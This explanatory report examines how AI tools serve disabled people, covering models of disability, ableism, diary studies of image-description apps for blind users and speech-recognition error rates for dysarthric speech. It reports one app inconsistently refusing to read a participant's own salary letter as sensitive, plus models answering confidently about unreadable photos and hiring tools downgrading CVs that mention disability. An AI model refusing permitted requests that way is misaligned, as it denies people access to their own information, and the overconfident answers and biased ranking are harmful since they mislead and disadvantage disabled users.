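# Disability and the Debate over AI Use: Access, Costs and the Charge of Ableism

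## What do disability, access and ableism mean in arguments about AI?

Disabled people use artificial intelligence (AI), and others use it on them. A blind person may use an app to read a letter aloud, and an employer may use software to rank that same person's job application. Much of the newer software is generative AI, which produces text, images, speech or code on request. Schools, universities and employers are now writing rules about who may use it and for what. Disabled people take different sides in the resulting dispute, and some defenders of AI use call the objections ableist.

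Four kinds of tool come up again and again:

- Image description turns a photograph, a screen or a live camera view into words for a blind person to hear or read in braille.
- Speech recognition turns speech into text, for captions, dictation or voice commands.
- Speech generation turns text into a spoken voice, for people who do not speak or who prefer listening to reading.
- Writing and planning assistants, mostly chatbots, draft and simplify text, summarise it, or break a task into steps.

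### Who counts as disabled

The current official figure for disabled people in the United Kingdom is 16.7 million, or one in four. It comes from the Department for Work and Pensions' *Family Resources Survey* (2026), which covers April 2024 to March 2025. Ten years earlier the figure was 12.9 million, or one in five. The survey follows the core definition of disability in the Equality Act 2010, which is a physical or mental impairment with a substantial and long-term negative effect on normal daily activities. It covers only private households, so it excludes people in care homes.

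Estimates of how many people are disabled depend heavily on how disability is defined. In the European Union, 23.9% of people aged 16 or over had a disability in 2024, but only 6.7% reported a severe limitation, according to the Eurostat data in EPR's *Nearly a Quarter of People Aged 16 and Over in the EU*. For the United States, CDC's *Disability Impacts All of Us* puts the share at more than one adult in four, while the Washington Group's *Country Disability Report United States* (2025) gives 8.3%. Part of that gap arises because the lower figure is adjusted to the age profile of the world population, which is younger than that of the United States. WHO's *Disability* (2023) puts the number of people worldwide with a significant disability at 1.3 billion, about 16% of humanity.

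For arguments about AI, the kinds of disability people have matter more than these totals. The Department for Work and Pensions found that 61% of disabled children in the UK have a social or behavioural impairment. Among disabled adults of working age, the most common impairments affect mental health (46%) and mobility (40%), while among disabled pensioners mobility impairments are the most common (68%). Many people report more than one impairment. In the United States, more adults have difficulty with cognition (13.9%) than with mobility (12.2%), according to the CDC.

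The popular picture of disability is narrower. In *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models*, Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) asked two image generators for a photo of "a person with a disability" and compared the results with the same models' pictures of blind people, deaf people and people with mobility impairments. The generic pictures most resembled those of people with mobility impairments. Such a narrow picture is a poor guide to whether AI helps disabled people, because a tool that greatly helps a blind student may do nothing for a classmate with chronic fatigue. The claim that "AI helps disabled people" therefore needs checking for each group and each tool.

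### One chart and two models of disability

Suppose a blind student opens an assigned reading for a statistics course. One page has a chart that the publisher saved as an image without a text description. The student's screen reader, a program that reads the contents of the screen aloud, can report only that there is an image. Why can't the student learn what the chart shows?

On the medical model of disability, the student cannot read the page because they cannot see. The disadvantage comes from the person's body or mind, so the natural remedies are to treat the eyes or provide a substitute for sight. On the social model, the student cannot read it because the publisher issued a chart without a description. The student would have been able to read the page if the publisher had attached a description and a table of the numbers.

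The best-known early statement of the social model is in *Fundamental Principles of Disability* (1976), the record of a meeting between two British organisations, the Union of the Physically Impaired Against Segregation and the Disability Alliance. The Union's speakers held that "it is society which disables physically impaired people". They used "impairment" for the condition of the body and "disability" for the exclusion that society added to it. They concluded that disabled people should take control of their own lives, and that professionals who wanted to help should commit themselves to promoting that control.

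Few people defend the medical model outright. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability* entry, doctors and philosophers mostly adopt it unintentionally, by overlooking what a person's surroundings contribute. The social model has open defenders and serious critics. The critics object that strong versions play down the impairment itself, since a person in constant pain stays in pain however well a building is designed. Defenders reply that the Union never denied this and only reserved the word "disability" for the part that society causes. Another objection is that the Union wrote only about physical impairment. Later activists and scholars widened the model to include mental and intellectual disabilities, which matters here because much of the argument over AI concerns people with dyslexia, autism or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The WHO takes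 a middle position, that disability results from the interaction between a health condition and a person's environment and circumstances.

The choice between the social and medical models does not settle what to do about AI. The student may accept the social model completely and still want an image-description app tonight, because the exam is on Friday and the publisher will not have fixed the chart by then. Using AI does not commit anyone to the medical model either, since the publisher could use the same software to draft the missing description and have someone check it, removing the barrier for every later reader. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry makes the general point that knowing what causes a disadvantage does not tell anyone how to remedy it, which also requires judgements about responsibility, respect and justice. The models do affect judgements about responsibility,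 because if the publisher caused the problem, it may be unfair to leave the student to solve it, even when the student can.

### Accessibility, accommodation and assistive technology

A publisher that attaches a description to the chart before anyone asks is providing accessibility, which means designing a thing so that disabled people can use it from the start. A university that has someone write a description for this student, on request, is making an accommodation, which British law calls a "reasonable adjustment". The screen reader and the image-description app are assistive technology, meaning any device or software that helps a disabled person do something.

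International human-rights law distinguishes accessibility from accommodation. Accessibility is a duty owed to disabled people as a group, and it applies before anyone asks. States may phase it in, but institutions cannot refuse it because it is burdensome. Accommodation is owed to an individual from the moment that person needs it, unless it would place an undue burden on the institution. A student who relies on accommodation therefore has to ask for it, and may have to wait or argue. Accessibility spares students this, but designers cannot foresee every need, so some will still have to request accommodation.

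The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Assistive technology device* entry, which governs special education, defines assistive technology as any item or product that increases, maintains or improves what a disabled child can do, including products bought off the shelf. It excludes only surgically implanted medical devices. An ordinary chatbot can therefore be assistive technology for one pupil and a convenience for a classmate. A school that bans the chatbot by name takes it from both, unless it gives the disabled pupil an exemption, a clause that allows disabled people to use a tool the rule forbids to others.

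### Ableism, with and without hostility

Ableism means treating disabled people, or disabled ways of doing things, as lesser. *Rights of persons with disabilities* (Devandas-Aguilar, 2019), a report by the United Nations' Special Rapporteur on the subject, describes it as a value system in which people consider certain typical features of body and mind essential to a life of value. According to the report, such assumptions lead to open cruelties, such as the forced sterilisation of disabled women, and to less obvious omissions, such as policies that ignore the extra costs of living with a disability.

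People can be ableist without ill will. One lecturer might ban dictation software because they think students who cannot type do not belong at university. Another might ban "all AI tools" without thinking about the student who dictates every essay. That student would be in the same position in both courses. Only the first lecturer is hostile, but many disabled people would call both rules ableist.

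The US Supreme Court considered this distinction in *Alexander v. Choate* (1985). Tennessee planned to cut the number of hospital days that Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, would pay for from 20 a year to 14. The cut looked neutral, but 27.4% of the disabled Medicaid patients who used hospitals had needed more than 14 days, against 7.8% of the others. Tennessee argued that the law on disability discrimination in federally funded programmes covered only deliberate discrimination. The Court declined to read the law so narrowly. It wrote that Congress had seen discrimination against disabled people as mostly the product of "thoughtlessness and indifference", and that barriers such as steps are not built in order to keep wheelchair users out.

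Tennessee still won. The justices were equally unwilling to hold that every rule with a heavier effect on disabled people is unlawful, since officials would then have to study how almost everything they did affected disabled people. They asked whether disabled patients still had "meaningful access" to the benefit, and found that they did, because everyone could use the same 14 days.

The case is about Medicaid, and a lawful rule can still be ableist, but the reasoning applies fairly well to AI. A rule can be ableist even if nobody meant harm, though a heavier burden on disabled people is not enough by itself to make it so. It also matters what the rule keeps them from doing and whether they have another way to do it. Much of the dispute over whether objectors to AI are ableist arises because some people use the word to describe a motive and others use it to describe an effect.

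### Technoableism

Enthusiasm for technology can also be ableist. Ashley Shew, a scholar of technology and society at Virginia Tech who is a hard-of-hearing amputee, uses the word "technoableism" for the belief that technology is the solution to disability. Shew (2021), in *Technoableism and future AI*, finds two assumptions behind this belief: that disability is always bad, and that it is a problem of the individual, regardless of context, environment and community. Most of her examples come from news stories in which reporters describe small inventions as life-changing, portray the designers as heroes, and interview makers and carers but not disabled users.

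Shew uses a prosthetic leg and hearing aids, and says that disabled people may like and want technologies. She objects to the story told about them, in which a device rescues a pitiable person and nobody removes the steps at the entrance. In a passage from her book *Against Technoableism*, reproduced on the website Stimpunks, she adds that people who expect one device to "fix" someone stop noticing the poor design, the constant maintenance, the bills that insurance will not pay and the lack of social support.

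In research on AI, *Cripping AI* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives similar examples, such as systems that smooth out a stutter or train autistic people to behave as non-autistic people do. The developers of these systems treated the non-disabled way of speaking or behaving as the standard and designed the software to bring disabled people's speech or behavior closer to it. Captions for deaf viewers don't depend on that assumption. A charge of technoableism is therefore a criticism of a belief and the choices that follow from it. Whether it applies to a particular product is a separate question, which the product's users are well placed to answer.

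### Three costs that the debate runs together

People who argue about AI and disability often talk past each other because they have different costs in mind.

Using AI creates risks and extra work for disabled people themselves. Generative models sometimes hallucinate, or present a false statement as fact. If an app tells the blind student that the line on the chart rises when it falls, the student cannot catch the mistake at a glance as a sighted classmate could. The time, effort and risk of checking are the verification burden, which falls hardest on people who lack the sense or skill that the tool stands in for. *AI Must Be Anti-Ableist and Accessible*, an opinion column in Communications of the ACM, warns that even a carefully built system may give disabled users no accessible way to verify its output. Some tools also require work before they are useful. Tang and colleagues note that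 a system that adapts to an individual often needs that person to supply data and help tune it.

Going without AI can also put people at a disadvantage. A tool's price or design can keep someone from using it, just as a rule can. For example, many people with speech impairments can't use a voice assistant that needs clear speech. How much someone loses without a tool also depends on what everyone else has. Naraghi, Nierling and Wölfel argue in *Enabling Dilemma of AI for Disabled Individuals* that AI could give disabled people more control over their own lives and still leave them further behind, if the rest of society gains faster. They base this possibility on a reading of 48 online documents about inclusive AI, and did not measure whether it is happening. Their argument does explain why banning one student from using AI feels different from banning the whole class.

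One person's use of AI can also harm others. Objections about energy, or about the artists and writers whose work went into training the models, concern this kind of harm. The people harmed may themselves be disabled, and may never have used the software. The column in Communications of the ACM gives the example of AI systems that rank job applicants and mark down CVs that mention a disability.

A hypothetical job vacancy shows how questions of access and ableism can affect disabled people differently. A blind recruiter receives two hundred CVs, many in layouts that a screen reader garbles, and uses an AI tool to summarise and rank them. The recruiter has no quick way of knowing when the tool misreads a date, but is held responsible for the error. The company forbids applicants to use AI, so a dyslexic applicant who normally drafts with a chatbot spends a weekend on the covering letter and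 still sends it with mistakes. Another disabled applicant, who uses no AI, lists an award from a disability charity, and the tool ranks the application lower because of it. Removing the tool would protect this applicant but leave the recruiter with two hundred CVs, many of which the screen reader cannot handle. Lifting the ban on applicants' use of AI would help the dyslexic applicant but change nothing for the other two.

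## How well does AI describe the visual world to blind people?

The blind student with the undescribed statistics chart can now photograph the page and hear a description within seconds. The software has improved a great deal since 2023 and describes ordinary photographs well. It makes mistakes much more often when the user asks about details, especially printed ones, and the user often cannot tell which answers are wrong.

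### From photograph to answer

Two of the best-known apps are Be My AI, from the company Be My Eyes, and Microsoft's Seeing AI. Both use multimodal models, generative models that accept pictures as well as text. The user takes a photo, and the phone's screen reader speaks a description. The user can then type or dictate a question about the photo, such as how much sugar a cereal contains.

Gonzalez Penuela, Hu and colleagues (2025) modelled an app on the commercial ones and describe how it works in *Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation*. The app sends the user's photo to an AI model with a written instruction from the developer, for example to mention whatever would be useful to a blind person. The model converts the photo into numbers and produces its text a fragment at a time, picking each fragment from those it calculates to be likely. When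 the user asks a question, the app sends the photo again, along with the question and the conversation so far.

No separate step in this sequence checks the finished answer against the photo. Chance and the wording of the question also affect the result. In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) report that Google's Gemini model said the clothes in an outfit didn't really match when asked "Do they match?", but called them a fairly standard casual combination when asked "Do they go well with each other?"

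Blind people had remote help long before these models existed. *Misfitting With AI* (Alharbi, Lor and colleagues, 2024) lists the main services. VizWiz passed a photo and a question to crowd workers, Be My Eyes connects users to sighted volunteers, and Aira connects them to trained agents for a fee. Human helpers cope well with complicated or subjective questions, but users may have to wait for help, pay for it, or show a stranger something private, such as a bank statement. Older software, including the first versions of Seeing AI, could read printed text aloud, recognise common products and briefly caption a scene, but it could not hold a conversation about the picture.

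### The Cornell diary studies

The fullest record of how the newer apps perform in daily life is a Cornell University study, *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026). Twenty blind and low-vision people used VisionPal, an app that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, for two weeks between October and December 2024 and produced 551 diary entries. Each entry included a photo, the app's description and any conversation that followed, and most also included the user's ratings.

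Participants took about two thirds of the photos in people's homes, often to identify an object or read a label. Less predictably, a potter asked how his clay pieces would look to a sighted person, and a Paralympic athlete checked on her guide dog while she ran on a treadmill.

The researchers scored each opening description from 1 to 3, where 3 meant no hallucinations, 2 meant one and 1 meant two or more. The average was 2.9, and 505 descriptions had no hallucinations. In one mistake, VisionPal described a charger for watch batteries as a dial for adjusting volume or light.

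That is a very good result, but the test was easy. The researchers had instructed the model to keep each opening description to one sentence, which gave it few chances to make a mistake. They also counted only false statements, not omissions, which can mislead just as badly. In an earlier Cornell study, a woman who wanted a chapel to herself concluded that it was empty because the description mentioned no people. A description that missed someone in the pews would still have earned a 3 under the 2026 scoring.

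VisionPal did much worse on follow-up questions. Participants asked 626 of them, and the researchers judged that the photo contained enough information to answer 549. The table shows how VisionPal handled those 549, with separate results for the largest group, questions about text and graphics.

| Outcome | All answerable questions (549) | Text and graphics (156) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, or incomplete but with nothing false | 346 (63.0%) | 64 (41.0%) |
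| Wholly or partly false | 122 (22.2%) | 54 (34.6%) |
| App declined to answer | 59 (10.8%) | 28 (17.9%) |
| Off-topic reply or technical failure | 22 (4.0%) | 10 (6.4%) |

These percentages include the questions VisionPal left unanswered. Of the 468 answers it gave, 26% contained something false. Among answers about text and graphics, the share was 46%. Many of these errors were small and easy to believe, such as a wrong address, a wrong cooking time, or a medicine dose of 100 mg instead of 200 mg. One man asked whether there was blue mould on his cheese. VisionPal answered that none was visible, but a friend nearby could see it.

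The table also leaves out the 77 questions that could not be answered from the photo, for instance because it was blurred or cut off the label. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues observed that the model tended to answer confidently even when text was unreadable. A blind user cannot easily tell that a photo is unreadable, so these errors matter as much as the others.

Most of the app's refusals occurred because the model treated the content as sensitive, which it did inconsistently. The app transcribed one participant's letter about his salary in full but would not read a similar letter for another. Developers presumably add such safeguards to protect people's privacy, but in this case they prevented the second participant from reading his own mail.

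Participants still rated the app's information 3.76 out of 5 for trust and 4.13 for satisfaction, and only 26 of the 446 trust ratings fell below the midpoint. The low ratings typically came from people who had noticed an error, like the man with the cheese or a traveller who boarded a plane with the wrong seat number. So the trust scores probably depend more on how many errors people noticed than on how many there were. *Beyond Alternative Text* (2026), which concerns scientific documents, makes the related point that evaluators need to separately assess how helpful an answer seems, whether it is correct and how easily the user can check it.

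The participants were all experienced users of such apps, so beginners might get worse results. The researchers had also told them not to rely on the app alone for critical decisions, so the study cannot show how much harm the app's errors would do to people without that warning.

#### How much better than the old software?

The same group had run a similar study before multimodal models reached these apps. *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications* (Gonzalez, Collins and colleagues, 2024) collected 316 usable entries from 16 people over two weeks. The study's app could not read text, and it used Microsoft captioning software that Seeing AI also used. The descriptions' average accuracy was 1.96 out of 3. Of the descriptions, 101 mostly matched what a sighted person would see, and 114 did not match at all.

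The apparently large rise from 1.96 to 2.9 compares scores that measure slightly different things. In the earlier study, researchers asked how well a description matched a sighted person's view of the photo, so a vague caption could lose marks even if nothing in it was false. The satisfaction ratings are easier to compare because both groups used the same five-point scale, and these rose from 2.76 to 4.13. Trust also rose, from 2.43 on a four-point scale in the earlier study to a later score that converts to 3.07 on that scale. The people and tasks were different, but the improvement is too large and consistent for those differences to account for all of it.

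#### Five questions, one wrong answer

Suppose a blind cook asks five questions while making dinner. If each answer has a 22.2% chance of containing something false, and the errors are independent, the chance that all five answers are free of falsehoods is 0.778⁵, or about 29%. The cook therefore has about a 71% chance of getting at least one wrong answer.

The 71% figure assumes that errors are independent, which is probably not a very good assumption. If all five questions concern the same blurred photo of a packet, the answers are likely to be wrong together. The app also sends its earlier answers back to the model with every new question, so one mistake can lead to another. If the five answers were always either all right or all wrong, the chance of at least one error would stay at 22.2%. With some clustering, it would lie between 22% and 71%. The chance also depends on the kind of question.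 Five independent questions about text, each with a 34.6% error rate, would give an 88% chance of at least one false answer.

A simple count needs no such assumption. The 122 false answers work out at about six for each participant in two weeks.

### What newer models change

The Cornell results are for an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and models have improved since then. *VIABench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 761 videos. Blind people had filmed or shared 530 of these, and trained annotators filmed the rest to imitate them. GPT-5 scored 62.9 out of 100 on questions about the videos, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.8 and GPT-4o 56.6. GPT-5 also graded the answers, which may have raised its own score.

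The models did much worse when they had to warn the user without being asked. GPT-5 averaged 21.9 on this task, scoring 8.7 for pedestrian traffic lights and 6.0 for crosswalks. Sometimes a model interpreted the scene correctly but gave instructions that assumed the user could see, such as telling someone who needed help finding an object to "pick it up".

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so even this comparison leaves out models released in 2026. Today's apps probably make fewer mistakes than VisionPal did, but no one will know how many fewer until someone repeats the diary study with current models.

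Better models can still invent things. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports how several models from 2025 responded when asked to identify the celestial object in an image. Gemini 3 Pro described Mars with a polar ice cap at the bottom, GPT-4.1 described Saturn and its rings, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described the Moon. All three descriptions were fabricated. These few examples don't establish an error rate, but they show that vivid detail is not evidence that a description comes from the picture.

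*From White Canes to Edge AI* (2026), a survey of navigation aids, concludes that the main obstacle is now reliability rather than capability, since a wrong answer about a medicine dose or a crossing signal can injure someone. In one test it reports, people wearing smart glasses had to reach for an object. A system running locally was faster than a large cloud model and less likely to send them in the wrong direction. For some tasks, then, a narrower tool may serve blind people better than the newest general model.

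### Checking what one cannot see

In autumn 2023, when most of the apps still used the older software, Alharbi and colleagues interviewed 26 blind people about how they cope with the burden of checking AI descriptions. People usually began by trying an app on things they already knew, to learn where it failed. One took Be My AI to a familiar bar and found that it listed brands the bar did not sell. Others relied on touch and sound. When an app reported a possible ice pop, one participant could feel through the cellophane that it was corn on the cob. Another could tell tins of beans from tins of tomatoes by shaking them.

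They also asked sighted people, either in passing or, for important matters, by arrangement. Some ran the same photo through a second app, which did not always help. One person who photographed a room was left unsure whether an object in it was a clock or a hat.

Some mistakes are obvious. Experienced users know that "dot corn" in a web address means "dot com", and they correct it without thinking. Other mistakes are plausible. Seeing AI told one participant to complete some paperwork by October 1st because the page said 10/01, which meant 10 January. A user without other information would have had no reason to question the date. Multimodal models may make this problem worse even as they make fewer errors overall, because they write fluently whether or not they are right.

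People catch errors most easily when they already know roughly what the answer should be. A participant of Cambodian background rejected a description of an animal on a shirt because none of the shirts in the wardrobe had one. The picture was of an Apsara, a figure from Cambodian dance. *More Than Just Access* (Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter, 2026) found the same pattern in interviews with 19 blind and low-vision people. One caught a mistake in a measurement only because they knew the subject. The paper points out that people often turn to the app because they have no other source, so they have nothing to check its answers against.

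*"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), a study of blind programmers, notes that even deciding whether to check an answer takes effort. The user has to weigh how much is at stake, how believable the answer sounds and whether it can be checked at all.

Software could take over some of this work. Chen and colleagues asked 15 blind people to pick out unreliable claims in descriptions of nine difficult images. With a single description, participants flagged an average of 0.53 claims per image and rated its reliability 5.78 out of 7. When the researchers gave them a summary of where nine descriptions, three from each of three models, agreed and disagreed, they flagged 2.62 claims per image and their rating fell to 3.93.

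The comparison slightly favors nine descriptions over one, since nine contain more errors to find. If the models share a mistake, comparing their descriptions won't reveal it to the user. When people in the experiment judged a single description, they flagged 24 claims, 13 of them because detail was missing. Missing detail is a poor sign of hallucination, since hallucinations supply plenty of detail.

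*Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) describes an earlier system, ImageExplorer, that let blind people explore a picture in layers by touch and made them more sceptical of AI errors.

### Verification disability and compelled reliance

*Playing telephone with generative models* (Elavsky and Bearfield, 2025) offers two terms for situations in which users can't check a model's output. "Verification disability" means lacking adequate means to test the information a model provides. The term applies the social model of disability, attributing the inability to check to how the system presents its answer rather than to the user's eyesight. A sighted person can therefore have a verification disability too, for instance when one program passes its output to another and nobody sees the original. "Compelled reliance" occurs when the user has no reasonable alternative to trusting the model entirely.

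Their argument explains why careful people come to rely on a tool they know is fallible. If an app is right most of the time, someone who always trusts it will do better overall than someone who always distrusts it, so trusting it is sensible. But a user who trusts every answer won't notice when the app gets a dose wrong. One of the Cornell participants gradually stopped cross-checking as the app kept giving correct answers.

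To illustrate the danger, Elavsky and Bearfield had a model describe a bar chart about theft in the United States, gave the description to a fresh copy of the model to draw, and repeated the process. The original chart put losses from wage theft at more than $19 billion. GPT-4o's redrawn version changed this to exactly $19.1 billion. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 also altered the other bars, raising robbery from $0.34 billion to $0.5 billion. When the researchers finally asked for a description for a blind reader, both models left out significant information and credited the data to an "Economic Policy Foundation" instead of the Economic Policy Institute.

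This demonstration used one chart and a set-up designed to bring out failures, so it cannot show how often such errors occur. Most users hear a description of the original picture, not of a copy of a copy. But the errors would be especially serious for the student with the statistics reading, because an approximate figure became a precise one, and a student who could not see the chart would have had no reason to doubt it.

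How much blind people have to rely on an AI description depends on the situation. The people Alharbi and colleagues interviewed were far from passive, and many could turn to volunteers, friends or a second app. Someone alone at night with two similar medicine bottles may have none of these. If a publisher supplies the table of numbers behind a chart, blind readers don't have to rely on the description, because they can check it against the data.

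### What users gain

Blind people go on using these apps in full knowledge of the errors, and they have good reasons.

AI descriptions can give blind people more privacy. Sharma, Ide and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 blind and low-vision people for *Before, I Asked My Mom, Now I Ask ChatGPT*. Some had used AI to interpret pregnancy tests and mammograms; without it, another person would have learned the result first. One woman used to send photos of herself to her mother or a friend before posting them, in case there was a bra hanging in the background, but now she asks an app. Another participant no longer has to hand an unlocked phone to a stranger to get directions.

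This privacy is only partial, because the photo goes to a company instead. One man would not let AI process a picture from an expensive restaurant because he feared someone might use it to take away his disability benefits. Most of the people Dey and colleagues interviewed had thought about the tradeoff and accepted it, with one saying that "convenience kind of wins".

The apps are also quick and always available. In the earlier Cornell study, a woman identified a pair of sunglasses without phoning her husband. A man sharing a hotel room photographed the other bed to check whether his roommate was in it, which he preferred to feeling around with his hands. Over a week, these small uses add up to many fewer favours, so people can save their requests for occasions that need a person. Dey and colleagues found that people valued this for the sake of their relationships as well as their independence.

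The error rates in this section compare an app's answers with those of a sighted person looking at the same photo. For many questions no such person is available, so the fair comparison is with no description at all, and even a flawed answer can be useful. One Cornell participant asked about the unlabelled buttons above his aeroplane seat. The reply was inaccurate but still helped him begin to make sense of the panel, and he thought this kind of access could be "really life-changing".

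The argument is strong for the sculptures, the guide dog and the aeroplane buttons, where a mistake does little harm, but much weaker for medicine. Someone who can't read the dose will usually stop and find out, but may take the wrong dose if an app reads it out incorrectly. Most blind users seem to judge these risks about right. The people whom Dey and colleagues interviewed gave the apps everyday tasks and preferred a human for medical, financial and navigational ones. But this leaves users to recognise beforehand which questions are dangerous, even when they seem harmless, like one about a date on a form.

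The student's chart falls somewhere in between. A student who has heard no description at least knows that something is missing and can ask the lecturer for the figures, but may not think to ask after hearing a fluent description that is slightly wrong. With the exam on Friday, it still makes sense to use the app tonight and to ask for the figures as well.

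## How well do AI captions and speech tools serve deaf people and people with speech disabilities?

Speech recognition now captions one clear speaker about as accurately as many human captioners do, but it still fails many people whose own speech is hard to understand. A deaf student on the same statistics course can use its captions to follow the lecturer, but a classmate with cerebral palsy may find that it garbles every sentence they dictate.

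### How recognisers learn, and why unusual speech defeats them

Developers train a speech recogniser on recordings paired with transcripts. The software turns the sound into numbers, from which a neural network predicts the text a piece at a time. When a prediction differs from the transcript, the training procedure adjusts the network slightly. OpenAI trained its Whisper recogniser on 680,000 hours of audio, and a later version on about 5 million hours.

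Most of those recordings are of people with typical speech. People with dysarthria, which is speech impaired by weak or poorly controlled muscles, may blur consonants, distort vowels and speak at an uneven pace, and the network has had few examples of such speech to learn from. It also relies on which words usually go together, so it can turn unclear speech into a fluent sentence that nobody said. Condado and Lobo (2026), in *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities*, cite research in which Whisper occasionally invented whole phrases, and did so more often for speakers with aphasia, a language disorder.

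### Counting errors

The usual measure of a recogniser is its word error rate. To calculate it, researchers compare the transcript with what the person said, count the words wrongly substituted (S), dropped (D) and added (I), and divide by the number of words spoken (N):

Word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

*The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the worse transcript has the lower error rate. Someone asks "how do you spell exercise". One system wrote "how do you feel exercise", which gets one of the five words wrong, an error rate of 20%. Another wrote "how to spell exercise", which replaces "do" with "to" and drops "you", an error rate of 40%. The second question is still understandable, but the first makes no sense. On a separate score for meaning, based partly on human readers' judgements, the first transcript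 got 41.84% and the second 90.36%.

Some speech recognition errors disappear when a synthetic voice reads the text aloud. Condado and Lobo give the example of a recogniser that turns "I want ice cream" into "I want I scream". Two of the four words are wrong, but nobody listening will notice.

Zheng and colleagues found that ranking speech recognisers by word error rate gave nearly the same order as ranking them by the meaning score. Word error rate is therefore a reasonable way to choose between products, but a poor guide to whether a listener will understand any particular request.

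### The Speech Accessibility Project

Much of the recent progress in recognising impaired speech comes from the Speech Accessibility Project at the University of Illinois. It collects recordings from people with Parkinson's disease, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome, stroke or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that progressively paralyses the muscles. The project's 2025 challenge used about 415 hours of speech from 524 people. Teams trained their systems on part of this speech, and the organisers tested the systems on speakers and sentences not in the training data.

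The baseline, a version of Whisper with no extra training, had a word error rate of 17.82%. The best of the 22 teams reached 8.11% by training a public NVIDIA model further on the project's recordings and averaging several versions of the result. The training set was only about 290 hours long, so a lack of suitable recordings probably caused much of the original problem.

The 8.11% figure mainly describes people with Parkinson's disease, who supplied 73.4% of the training speech and 75.9% of the test speech. For most of 2023, the project recruited only people with Parkinson's. Many of the speakers were also fairly easy to understand. *Augmenting Dysarthric Speech Severity Assessment with MOS Supervision* (2026) notes that speech therapists' ratings of the recordings lean heavily towards minimal loss of intelligibility.

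#### Results by severity

Alsayegh and Masood (2026), in *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, tested eight commercial services in September 2025 on recordings of eight people with cerebral palsy or ALS. For mild dysarthria, word error rates ran from 0.9% to 7.6%, and most were below 4%, so people with mild dysarthria can expect roughly the service that other people get. The rates were 17.7% to 31.6% for moderate dysarthria and 51.8% to 68.8% for severe dysarthria, where even the best system got about half the words wrong.

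Those figures are rough because only four speakers had severely impaired speech, and their results varied widely. Averaged across the services, the error rate was 49.3% for one of them and 77.5% for another. General-purpose models that accept audio, such as GPT-4o, did no better than ordinary speech recognisers on severely impaired speech. GPT-4o sometimes produced text in the wrong language, and instructing it to transcribe the English word for word cut its error rate on severely impaired speech from 60.1% to 52.9%.

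#### The second challenge

The Speech Accessibility Project's 2026 challenge has a better balance of conditions, and only 13 of the 193 people in its hidden test sets have Parkinson's disease. The project also made character error rate its main measure because it matches human judgements better than word error rate. It uses the same formula but counts letters instead of words.

Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, report a word error rate of 11.69% for their best entry on the first hidden test set, compared with 21.53% for the baseline. Their error rate is higher than the 2025 figure of 8.11%, but the test is harder, as the higher baseline shows. They also grouped 124 speakers from the challenge's development data by how many errors Whisper made on them, and measured the effect of fine-tuning on each group. The table shows character error rates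 for sentences not in the training data.

| Difficulty for Whisper | Speakers | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 37 | 2.38% | 1.91% |
| Moderate | 38 | 5.57% | 4.04% |
| Severe | 23 | 17.00% | 10.89% |
| Very severe | 26 | 51.88% | 30.62% |

Fine-tuning cut errors by the largest percentage, 41%, for the people whom speech recognisers serve worst. Nearly a third of the characters in their transcripts were still wrong, and Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether anyone could use the result.

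For new speakers, the same model's character error rate was 2.58% on sentences it had seen in training and 6.42% on new ones. A product demonstration that uses stock commands could therefore make a recogniser look far better than it would be in conversation.

Commercial products differ a great deal too. In 2026, Zoom tested its own transcription service and several competitors on the project's recordings. It reported word error rates of 5.72% for its own service, 11.99% for the best Microsoft system and 21.68% for one of OpenAI's. These averages can include very poor results for people with severe dysarthria, such as those that Alsayegh and Masood found. But with differences this large between products, someone who gave up on dictation after trying one app might do much better with another.

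### Training a recogniser on one person

Paulo Condado, a researcher in Portugal, has cerebral palsy, and strangers have trouble understanding his speech. His family and his colleague Fernando Lobo understand it almost perfectly because they have learned the patterns in it. Condado reasoned that a machine could learn them too.

Condado read 765 sentences of his own into a webcam microphone, 3 hours and 22 minutes of speech in total, and used the recordings to fine-tune Whisper on a desktop computer. For the test, Lobo wrote 100 new sentences without having seen the originals, and Condado recorded them on a different day. The word error rate fell from 30.4% to 12.4% for the larger Whisper model and from 49.2% to 17.0% for a smaller one.

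These results are for one man reading aloud in European Portuguese. Condado and Lobo report that the recogniser also seems to work in spontaneous conversation, though they have not yet measured this. Their results fit earlier research they cite, in which recognisers trained on one speaker sometimes did better than human listeners on short phrases.

Customisation may need much less recorded speech from people whose speech is closer to typical. *EvolveCaptions* (2025), a study of deaf and hard-of-hearing people's speech, reports that about five minutes of recordings per person reduced errors for all 12 users. General information about a speaker seems to be a poor substitute for recordings. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) reports that clinical descriptions of a person's speech improved the models' recognition little or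 not at all.

The drawback is that the person the product fails has to fix it. Reading aloud for three hours is tiring for many people with dysarthria, and the speech of someone with ALS may change within months, so the recordings go out of date. Condado is also a programmer with a powerful computer. He and Lobo have published their code and instructions so others can repeat the process, but most people would need help.

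### Automatic and human captions

Human live captioners are usually stenographers, who type on a shorthand keyboard, or respeakers, who repeat what they hear into speech recognition software trained on their voice. Fully automatic captions are now replacing both, in some institutions mainly to save money.

Regulators in several countries judge live captions by the NER model, which gives more weight to errors that do more harm. An evaluator deducts 1 point for an error that misleads the reader, 0.5 for one that causes confusion and 0.25 for one that does not affect understanding. If N is the number of words in the captions, E the points lost through editing, such as leaving something out, and R the points lost through misrecognised words, then:

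Accuracy = (N − E − R) / N × 100

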